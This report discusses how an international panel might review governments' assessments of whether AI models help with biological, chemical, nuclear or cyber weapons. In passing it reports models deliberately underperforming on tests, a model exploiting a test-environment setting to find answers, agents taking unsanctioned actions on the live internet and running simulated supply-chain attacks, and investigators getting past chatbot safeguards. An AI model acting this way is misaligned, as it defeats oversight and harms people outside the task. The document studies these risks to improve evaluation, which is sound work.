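# International expert review of national AI weapons-risk assessments

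## What an international review of national AI weapons-risk assessments would be

International expert review of national AI weapons-risk assessments is a proposal for checking how governments judge the risk that AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, help people build or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Some governments have set up institutes that test models for this risk, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Each government reaches its own conclusion, and another government that wants to rely on it has few ways to tell whether the tests were any good. Under the proposal, a multinational group of scientists would read each government's assessment, question the people who wrote it, and give an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without running any tests themselves.

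A national assessment is a government's own finding on how much an AI model helps with weapons, together with the tests and reasoning behind it. Some of that evidence may come from the company that made the model. The review panel is the multinational group that judges these assessments.

### Uplift and how testers measure it

The assessments estimate uplift, the extra ability to build or use a weapon that a person gains from an AI model compared with other available tools. A model that reproduces a textbook passage gives almost no uplift if the person could find the same passage with a search engine in a minute.

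The result of an assessment therefore depends heavily on what the model is compared with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares people who have a model with people who have only public tools, in this case an ordinary search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, instead compares Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3. That comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether its release makes matters worse, but Beam could add nothing to what Kimi K3 offers even if both offer much more than a search engine.

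Testers usually measure uplift in one of three ways. The cheapest is a set of technical questions with known answers, which testers can score and repeat on every new model within days. However, a high score doesn't show that the model would help someone do the laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between using an AI system to describe a biological threat and carrying out the design in a laboratory, especially for people without the relevant training. The study was a pilot, too small to give a statistically significant result.

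In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Gupta and colleagues value it for proving that a capability exists, but argue that it cannot by itself establish whether the model systematically helps non-experts. A virologist who extracts a correct protocol has shown that the model can produce one, but not that a novice would have known what to ask or recognised the right answer among wrong ones.

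The most direct method is a trial that compares people with and without the model. Gupta and colleagues ran a paper-based trial in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for invented scenarios. One group planned without the model and then revised with it, a second never had it, and a third had it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had written them. Uplift counted as material only if the difference was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model. Only the radiological domain met this standard. In the chemical domain, the model's help with the operational side of existing plans came close to the threshold, but the study recorded no material uplift. The finding therefore depends on the decision rule as well as the data, and readers can check the rule in the paper.

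*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. This result doesn't rule out a benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

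Another study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), got a very different result. Its participants worked through biology question sets on a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both results can be right. Hong and colleagues suggest that question sets, which experts write in technical language, overstate what a novice can get from a model, and that their own novices may have used the models badly. This is a problem for a review panel, because a government can, without falsifying anything, cite a small laboratory trial to clear a model or cite question sets to raise the alarm.

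### Why a badly tested model looks safe

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, added tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or repeated attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the target as the performance a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort.

If a model refuses most questions about pathogens, a tester who stops there will record a low score, but someone who removes the refusals by fine-tuning will get a much higher score from the same underlying model. The number of tries also affects the result. If a model solves a hard step on one try in ten, a tester who tries once will most likely see it fail, while twenty independent tries have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one success. An attacker must also be able to tell which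 try succeeded, which a novice may not. Somebody may also have altered the model so that it fails the tests while keeping the ability, and active elicitation is one way to check for this.

All these errors lower the measured capability, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reading test results as lower bounds. Poor elicitation can therefore produce a falsely reassuring finding, but not a false finding of dangerous capability. A panel with limited time should probably spend most of it checking the reassuring findings.

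Reviewers cannot simply ask whether the testers did enough, because nobody knows how much is enough. The Google DeepMind paper treats this as an open question, since some further improvement is always possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. If that is right, no national assessment can justifiably conclude that a model gives no uplift. It can report only that testers with a given level of skill, after a given amount of effort, found no more than a given amount of uplift.

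### From model to published finding

Suppose a mid-sized state's AI institute wants to know whether a new model would help a biology student produce a pathogen. The institute first writes down who the attacker is, what the attacker could use instead of the model, which steps towards a weapon to test, and what result would count as serious. It then obtains the model from the developer, ideally without the safeguards that block dangerous answers, and perhaps with the developer's own results. A team spends some weeks eliciting the model's capabilities. It runs question sets, brings in virologists to red-team the model and, if the budget allows, runs a trial. Analysts turn the results into a finding, such as "limited uplift for novices". Security officials remove anything that would help an attacker, and the minister publishes a summary.

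The review panel would start work after the analysts have written their finding, preferably before the minister publishes it. Its access could range from reading only the public summary to watching the institute run its tests. It could send back questions, ask for the dated plan that fixed the criteria in advance, and say where the conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. It would not operate the model, produce its own estimate of uplift or decide whether the model may go on sale.

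A competent reviewer can find some flaws in an assessment by reading the report, without access to the model. The Beam report, for example, concludes from a human trial that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material biological uplift. It acknowledges that the trial had few participants, an outlier large enough to matter and no statistically significant result. The conclusion does not follow, because a small, noisy trial that finds no difference between two models does not establish how much either one helps. However, the reviewer could not tell from the report whether the participants had used Beam well.

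Review differs from three other kinds of outside check, which are easy to run together with it.

| Check | What outsiders do | What a good result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Read and question the state's assessment | The reported evidence supports the finding | The record is false or leaves things out |
| Re-testing | Run tests on the model themselves | Another team gets similar results | Both teams elicited poorly, or tested different versions |
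| Inspection | Visit sites, examine equipment and logs, interview staff | The state did what it declared | The state ran a badly designed test, honestly |
| Certification | Compare a model or a testing body with an agreed standard | It meets the standard | The standard misses the real risk |

Re-testing is the most technically demanding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties when one country tests another's model: making sure it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. A review panel avoids most of the first two by taking the state's word, but it cannot confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Inspection could help with this, but the inspectors Scher and Thiergart describe would visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, so a state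 would have to agree to far more than handing over a report.

Reviewers would still have work to do even if inspection were perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule requiring states to test how far new models widen access to weapons of mass destruction. It points out that confirming a model's score does not settle whether the score addresses the concern behind the rule, which takes a separate analysis. A review panel would offer roughly that analysis. Certification needs a standard, and the UK institute had not yet published its proposals for international technical standards when IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* appeared around the start of December 2026.

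### Who appoints, what reviewers see, what they catch

One question in designing such a panel is who appoints the reviewers. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026, that governments need scientific assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. This general tension would be especially sharp for a weapons panel, because it would review the conduct of the governments that set it up. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also noted that many countries lack the expertise to assess AI systems, as TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reported in November 2026. Reviewers who know the work well may therefore come mainly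 from the few states and companies that do it.

Another question is what the reviewers may see. The Singapore Consensus notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A reviewer would most want to examine those methods, so secrecy would most restrict review of the part of the assessment where weaknesses are hardest to spot from outside.

Reviewers could detect some weak testing from documents alone. Testing is weak if it would probably miss real uplift, whether through poor design, little effort or intent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies from their text, gave one developer 50% on elicitation because its policy listed suitable methods but never justified why they would match a real attacker's efforts. But reviewers may not be able to tell when a report describes a few hours of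 careless prompting as thorough elicitation, and a government that intends to mislead them has a strong incentive to make its report convincing.

### What evidence there is

No international body now has a mandate to review states' assessments of AI weapons risk. The UN's scientific panel on AI comes closest in name, but it writes non-prescriptive reports on AI in general and covers only non-military uses (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Recent diplomacy has not created such a mandate. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The Paris text of the same month backs independent assessments and a public directory of non-sensitive results, though Libnanews' *International security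 of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. The British proposal for the 2027 G20 summit would have independent experts assess companies. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the United States and China plan to share best practices for testing advanced models, which is far less than judging each other's results.

The proposal has no track record, so anyone weighing it has to rely on indirect evidence. Some limits of a review follow from what a report can contain. For example, no reader can detect a test that the state ran and left out if nothing else in the record hints at it. But this reasoning cannot establish how often states would omit tests, or how often reviewers would miss visible errors.

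Experiments can measure that. A researcher who plants known flaws in a document can count how many the reviewers find, and an organiser who sends laboratories samples with known contents can count how many they identify. But these experiments are artificial. The reviewers face no government with an interest in the answer, and a sample with known contents is much simpler than an AI model whose full abilities nobody knows.

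Outside reviews of AI developers' reports cover the right subject matter and involve real secrets. However, the true level of uplift usually stays unknown, so we can see what the reviewers noticed but learn little about what they missed. These reviews also involve companies, which cannot refuse or retaliate in the ways a state can.

The best evidence of how states would respond to such a review comes from the records of institutions that already review them on nuclear safety, greenhouse gas reporting and illicit finance. Those records can show whether governments let reviewers in, answer their questions and act on criticism. They are weaker evidence of how well reviewers would detect problems in an AI assessment. A nuclear regulator has offices and written procedures that a visiting team can examine, and emissions inventories follow agreed methods. AI testing has no settled method yet, and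 a model's hidden abilities give a visiting team much less to examine.

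## How states assess AI weapons risk now, and how much of the evidence comes from developers

A review panel would have to work with the assessments that governments produce. The British and American testing programmes are the best known, and both rely on AI companies to provide unreleased models voluntarily. The European Union can compel companies to provide information, but that information is initially the company's own account. China requires companies to file their AI services with a regulator, which falls short of testing them for weapons uplift.

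### Testing in Britain, the United States, the EU and China

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) collaborates voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It designs many of its own tests. To test cyber attack skills, it builds simulated computer networks, called ranges, that a model has to break into step by step. In October 2026, it published a study of whether AI coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information.

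AISI designed a cyber test in July 2026 but could run it only on model versions that the companies had agreed to provide. According to OpenAI, AISI set the boundaries of the simulated network, gave the AI agents live internet access, and switched off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. *Civil Service World*'s "AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing" adds that the two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, were not on sale in the configuration that AISI used.

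AISI publishes posts on named models. It also publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of cyber, chemistry and biology tests, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Trends Report covers how AI systems in general are changing. A panel would also need the records behind the finding on a particular model.

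The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main subjects. The administration did not disclose the agreements' details (*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*), so outsiders cannot tell what a company may refuse or what the government has promised to keep secret.

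An executive order of 2 June 2026 then moved part of the cyber work to the intelligence services. The National Security Agency (NSA) will run classified tests to identify the most capable models. The order is explicitly voluntary and disclaims any licensing power, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). One industry executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argues that the president could not have gone further without Congress, because no existing statute clearly lets him compel a company to submit a model. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) also describes a Senate bill that would make reviews mandatory and assign them to the Energy Department.

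The United States now publishes very little about its assessments. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that it had still not released the text. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the June order. Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to the White House about the reported pause. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)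 and had no permanent head and no recent publications. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. A panel that received American assessments under these conditions might get little more than their conclusions.

The EU AI Office is a regulator with legal guarantees of access to models. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site written soon after the Seoul summit of May 2024, contrasts these guarantees with the voluntary arrangements elsewhere. The AI Act lets the Office request documents from developers, evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, and impose sanctions. It also requires the developers of the most capable models to test them and document the results. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice send the Office a model report, which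 sets out the risks they considered, the tests they ran and why they consider the release acceptable. The EU therefore has the strongest legal powers of the four, but it still usually starts with evidence from tests that the developer designed and ran. The independence of EU findings will depend on how often the Office also runs its own tests.

In China, companies have had to file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration since 2023. In the filing, the provider describes its service to the regulator. To review a Chinese assessment, a panel would first need the Chinese government to say which body makes findings on weapons uplift and what tests that body relies on.

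### Sorting published findings by who produced them

On 28 September 2026, AISI published its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target will later install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The government ran the test itself, although OpenAI supplied the model. The test measured what Astra does without being asked, so a state could cite it as evidence of dangerous capability but not as an estimate of uplift.

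In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 and found that it trails the leading American closed models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so neither institute needed the developer's permission to test it.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also needed no one's permission to test chatbots. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested four public chatbots on attacks with explosives and attacks on the power grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* adds that outside experts judged the plans workable. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.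 A bigger problem for measuring uplift is that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI was right to ask which details had come from where, because the plans alone do not show how much the chatbots added.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the company's own assessment of the model that AISI tested. On biology, OpenAI treats Astra as High, meaning that it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, but not as Critical, which would mean that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

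The High finding is based on four question sets, and Astra passed OpenAI's threshold on three. It passed one of the three only because of how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra correctly answered 63% of the 60 questions in a set on hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, because the model might have known the answer, and the score rose to 90%. This is the cautious choice, but a government that used the 63% figure in its own report would conclude from the same run that Astra had missed the threshold.

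The finding that Astra is not Critical is based on four other tests, and Astra fell short on all of them. On one, which measures how well the model predicts bat coronaviruses' ability to enter cells, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says it was difficult to set. Three of the four tests use unpublished laboratory data from OpenAI's collaborators, so no state could repeat them from the published report.

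These findings had some outside confirmation from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It tested pre-release versions and recorded its highest score yet on its virology questions, 57.8%. But OpenAI had used 322 of SecureBio's virology questions for its own High finding, and had recorded a score of 56% before adjusting for refusals. The similar scores are good evidence that both organisations ran the questions properly, but much weaker evidence that the questions measure help with a weapon, because both organisations would be wrong if they don't. SecureBio also ran its own tests. In one, Astra wrote a plan for evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, which got full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted how practical it was. None of the SecureBio results in the report comes from repeating the four tests behind the assessment's more reassuring finding, that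 Astra is not Critical.

The cyber finding is more alarming, and outsiders confirmed only part of it. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical level, which requires the model to break into well-protected real systems without human guidance. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence on such targets came from OpenAI's own experts, who watched Astra break into a browser and an operating system that the company does not name. I still expect most reviewers to believe this result more readily than the biological one, because OpenAI must restrict its own product once it rates it Critical.

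| Finding | Who designed and ran the test | Label | What it needed from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra makes more unsanctioned attacks in simulation | AISI | Government's own test | A pre-release model with filters off |
| Kimi K3 trails US closed models on cyber | AISI and CAISI | Joint test | Nothing beyond the public download |
| Four chatbots gave usable attack information | GAO | Government's own test | Nothing beyond the public service |
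| Astra is High but not Critical in biology | OpenAI, partly with others' questions and data | Developer-supplied | The model, the thresholds and the results |
| Astra scores 57.8% on virology questions | SecureBio | Developer-supplied, since OpenAI reports it | The model and OpenAI's summary |
| Astra is Critical in cyber | OpenAI, with further tests by Irregular | Developer-supplied | The model, the hardened targets and the judgement |

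The label on the SecureBio row could change if SecureBio gave a government its full results directly. The government would then no longer depend on OpenAI's choice of what to report, though SecureBio would still have depended on OpenAI for the model.

### How a government's own test comes to depend on the company

Developers can most obviously influence the evidence by controlling access to their models. An institute that tests under a voluntary agreement has a reason to avoid quarrelling with the company, which can refuse access to its next model. The institute also has to test whichever version the company offers. *AI Safety Institutes* distinguishes access through an ordinary programming interface from access to a model's internals, and access before the model's final training from access only afterwards. An institute with narrower access may be unable to fine-tune away refusals, so its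 scores could be too low. Institutes that depend on companies for access can still publish unflattering results, as AISI did for Astra within four weeks of its launch.

Time matters for much the same reason. AISI found that letting an agent use more computing changes the capability that a test measures. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack, against a build that turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. It then needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to that release. An institute that had only a day for each target would have recorded a failure. The developer can start months earlier and repeat the test on every version.

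Results also depend on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps. OpenAI ran the browser test in its own Codex software, with up to 64 copies of the model working as subordinate agents. A government team can build its own scaffolding, which may be worse and make the model look weaker than it is, or it can borrow the developer's, including any flaws. Borrowed tests can have flaws too. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, some interim versions of the model worked out how many correct answers each problem had from the name of a setting in the test environment. OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts of the model's work. A state that had borrowed the test and looked only at scores would probably have missed it.

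Question sets spread in the same way, because good ones are expensive and few people can write them. Models may also have seen the material in public sets during training. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public cyber test, but OpenAI suspects that prior exposure inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that.

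One remedy is for governments to keep their own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American centre. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to every model. Keeping the questions secret protects the test but makes it harder to show to a foreign reviewer.

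### Most countries cannot test for themselves

The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI concluded in its first report that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models (Reuters summary, published in The Standard). The panel also called evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions for independent risk assessment "embryonic" (quoted in The Indian Express). The expertise is probably scarce because AI development is concentrated in two countries. By the panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

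A government that wants to catch up has to hire from the same small pool of specialists as the companies, which pay more. The British institute opened a San Francisco office to be near those specialists. Funding is limited even in the United States, which makes most of the models. The Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, argues that staff cuts have already eliminated decades of in-house cybersecurity expertise, and that the June order does not explain how the agencies it relies on will staff the new tests.

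Testing can also do harm if the testers cannot contain it. In AISI's July cyber test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. This happened at one of the most experienced institutes, so a state starting from nothing would need secure facilities as well as scientists. Most governments will therefore take their evidence from a company or another government for at least some years.

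### How several states can agree on the strength of one test

Suppose a developer runs a trial and reports that its new model gives novices no material help with a pathogen. One government has no virologists available, so it cites the trial. A second asks its institute to check, and the institute spends two weeks running the developer's question set in the developer's scaffolding. A third has no institute, so it cites the first two governments. Three national assessments now clear the model, all based on one company's idea of what a novice would need. A minister in a fourth country could truthfully say that every government that looked at the model had reached the same view.

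States that share a question set can be much more likely to all miss real uplift than states that test independently. Suppose each state's test has a 30% chance of missing it. If three states test independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose they share a question set that has a 20% chance of leaving out the skill that matters, in which case every state misses the uplift. If the questions are sound, each state still has a 12.5% chance of missing it through an error of its own. Each state's overall chance of missing it is still 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but the chance that all three miss it is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%, and adding more states cannot bring it below 20%.

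These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Agreement between states is much weaker evidence when their tests can fail for the same reason. If a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous before testing, and safe models always passed, three independent passes would cut that chance to about 3%. Three passes with the shared question set would leave it at about 17%, not much better than the 23% after a single pass.

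A multinational panel would be well placed to notice this, since it would read several states' assessments together. For every finding, it would need each state to declare who wrote the questions, who supplied the model and which version, whose scaffolding the testers used, and who ran the test. A government could disclose most of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker, but a state that had simply trusted a foreign partner's conclusion might not know the answers.

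### Should a national assessment use developers' evidence at all?

There is a strong case for states to use developers' evidence. The developer knows the model best and can test versions that outsiders never receive. It can read the model's reasoning and compare results throughout training. It also has more to spend. For its work on the Critical threshold, OpenAI convened 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders for two days and obtained unpublished laboratory data. Few governments could match this for each new model, and a state that refused all developer evidence would often have to base its finding on a worse test. Companies also sometimes report results that count against them, as OpenAI did on Astra's cyber abilities.

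The case against relying on developers' evidence is that the developer controls too many of the choices. It decides which tests to run, where to set the threshold, when to retire a test and what to publish. It also profits from releasing the model. OpenAI disclosed that it had replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology, and it reported the old results one last time. A less careful company could quietly replace tests until the results looked acceptable, and a government reading the final report would have no way to know. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that governments should not take AI's outputs entirely on institutional faith, without evidence they can verify. I think the same principle applies to safety findings, including those from a friendly government's institute.

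States should probably use developers' evidence but weigh it according to what it shows. If a developer reports dangerous capability in its own model, a government can usually act on that without repeating the work. But if the developer reports that a model is safe enough, the government should want at least one test that the company neither designed nor ran. A state with a small budget could have its own scientists write a modest set of questions and keep them private. Any errors in those questions would at least be unrelated to the company's.

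## What reviewers could be shown, and what each level of access can reveal

A state could tell a review panel who wrote its test questions and who supplied the model without revealing much sensitive information. The panel needs more sensitive material, such as the questions, the testers' methods and the model's answers, to judge the quality of the testing. Its access level, meaning how much of the evidence its members may see, therefore limits what it can find out.

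### Six ways a test can miss real uplift

Weak testing takes several forms:

- The sample is so small that real uplift would look like chance.
- The elicitation is poor.
- The testers had the wrong version of the model, such as an early one, or one with its safeguards switched on.
- The tasks don't suit the question, as when a quiz stands in for laboratory work.
- The state ran some tests and left the results out.
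- The analysts decided what would count as serious uplift after they had seen the results.

Honest testers who lack time or skill can easily make the first four mistakes. Leaving out results or moving thresholds is more often an attempt to look better, so a state is more likely to hide it from a panel.

### Five levels of access

At the lowest level, reviewers see only the public summary, a page or two that gives the finding, the model and the kinds of test. Secrecy is no obstacle because officials have already removed anything sensitive, but that leaves reviewers very little to judge. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that AI companies give to outside testers, and counts bare assertions about a company's internal results as minimal disclosure. It cites OpenAI's assurance to METR,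 a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A panel that received such an assurance from a government would know what the government believed but could not check it. Written questions help a little. For example, a state that left the number of participants out of its summary can usually supply that number without harm.

The full report adds the methods, sample sizes, thresholds and detailed results. It may also contain classified threat data, such as an intelligence agency's assessment of what a particular group knows and can buy. The state uses this assessment to decide which steps towards a weapon to test and how skilled its test participants should be. If officials black it out, reviewers can no longer tell whether the tasks were suitable. The state could instead describe the attacker without revealing the intelligence, for example as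 two biology graduates with six months and a rented laboratory. It could also let reviewers with a security clearance read the full version while the others read a redacted one. This would work between allies, but it is hard to imagine an American agency clearing a Chinese reviewer, or a Chinese agency clearing an American. On a multinational panel, the people who read the full version would mostly come from the state's allies.

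The next level adds protocols and raw logs, which include the exact questions and instructions, the dated test plan, and a record of every run with transcripts of the model's output. Charnock and colleagues note that reviewers could use full transcripts to tell whether a poor result reflects the model's real limits or inadequate testing, but warn that transcripts might contain information about specific pathogens, scaffolding, and weak points in the model's safeguards. One remedy they suggest is to redact whatever is not central to the result. This would often fail in biology, because the panel's virologist has to read the dangerous passage to judge whether it is correct.

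A secure reading room is more promising. Reviewers would travel to the testing institute, leave their phones outside, read under escort, and take away only notes that the staff had checked. The institute's computers would record which files each reviewer opened. Other industries already use on-site reading rooms and escorts for outside assessors. If there are thousands of transcripts, the reviewers should draw a random sample themselves, since the institute could otherwise select its best work.

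Some of this material belongs to the company that made the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points to the "clean teams" that firms use in mergers. Members of a clean team may read confidential documents but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The proposal also notes that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. A government that wants to show its files to a multinational panel might therefore need a legal exemption first.

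Everything up to this level is written material. A review that stops here, without access to the model or any repeat of the tests, is a document-only review.

Interviews with the testers can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as how long a team really spent on elicitation or why it abandoned a test. Researchers differ on how well interviews work against a state that wants to deceive. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on whether the people involved can lie undetected. A panel would often not need interviews to expose deception, since many weak programmes will be honest, and a tester who had three days for a job that needed three weeks may be glad to say so. The main obstacles are secrecy laws, officials who insist on sitting in, and testers' fear for their careers. Written questions avoid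 the security problem, but a ministry would probably draft the answers by committee. The panel would learn more by meeting testers one at a time, without their managers, and keeping to questions about method.

At the highest level of access, the panel chooses a test and watches the state's own team run it. The panel could pick one at random from the state's report or bring new questions the team has not seen. Harmless stand-in tasks, like those in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, would reduce the danger of showing foreigners something useful for a weapon. The developer would also have to agree to let outsiders watch its model at work, perhaps without its safeguards. Scher and Thiergart discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's sensitive data hidden from the other. But they doubt that existing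 AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Time would also limit a witnessed test. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. A panel on a short visit could watch a team run a question set, but not an eight-week trial.

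Even all five levels of access together would not be enough to catch a determined cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a "moderate" audit in which outsiders spend months reading a company's records, interviewing its staff and repeating a sample of its tests. Such an audit can detect cherry-picked results but not long-running concealment, and would cost $1 million or more by the paper's very rough estimate. To detect deliberate deception by a party with large resources, auditors would need tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. The paper describes this as infeasible today.

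### How chemical weapons inspectors handle secrets

States have already agreed to one system of graded access to sensitive material. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, allows the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect military and civilian sites. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out how its staff must treat what they learn.

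The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can designate what it hands over as confidential, and the OPCW then grades the material by sensitivity, using a classification system set out in a separate part of its confidentiality policy (OPCW, 1997). The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) lists two essential factors in the grading, which are how much damage disclosure could do and how much selective advantage it could give to whoever obtained the information. OPCW staff see only what they need to know. Photographs and plans that matter only for inspecting one facility can be kept locked up at that facility.

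The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. An inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the OPCW puts those facts into a less sensitive form before sending them to other states.

An AI panel could copy most of this. The logs would stay in the institute's reading room, and a statistician who needed only the scores would not see the pathogen transcripts. The panel would write a detailed report for the state it had reviewed and a less sensitive one for everyone else. The test of selective advantage suits elicitation methods well, because a leaked fine-tuning recipe might do the state little direct harm and still save a rival months of work.

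However, OPCW inspectors are employees. The Director-General can discipline them and can waive their legal immunity after a serious breach. The scientists on a part-time panel would return to a university, a government laboratory or perhaps a company that competes with the one whose model they had just studied, and they would still remember any good method they had learned. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about evaluators who work for several AI companies and might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

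The panel would also have less leverage than treaty inspectors. The Annex lets a state shield sensitive equipment and documents during an inspection, but the state must still demonstrate that it is complying with the treaty. A panel without a treaty could only ask the state to cooperate. The Annex is therefore good evidence that rules for graded access can be written in detail, but weaker evidence that states would accept them for a voluntary review.

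### Which flaws show at which level

The table gives a judgement of what an attentive reviewer could find at each level of access, assuming the state has not forged its records. Experiments have found that real reviewers miss some of what they are shown.

| Flaw | Public summary | Full report | Protocols and raw logs | Interviews with testers | Witnessed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample | Only if it gives the numbers | Yes | Yes | Adds little | Adds little |
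| Poor elicitation | No | Obvious cases only | Often, from the transcripts | Often | Yes, for the test watched |
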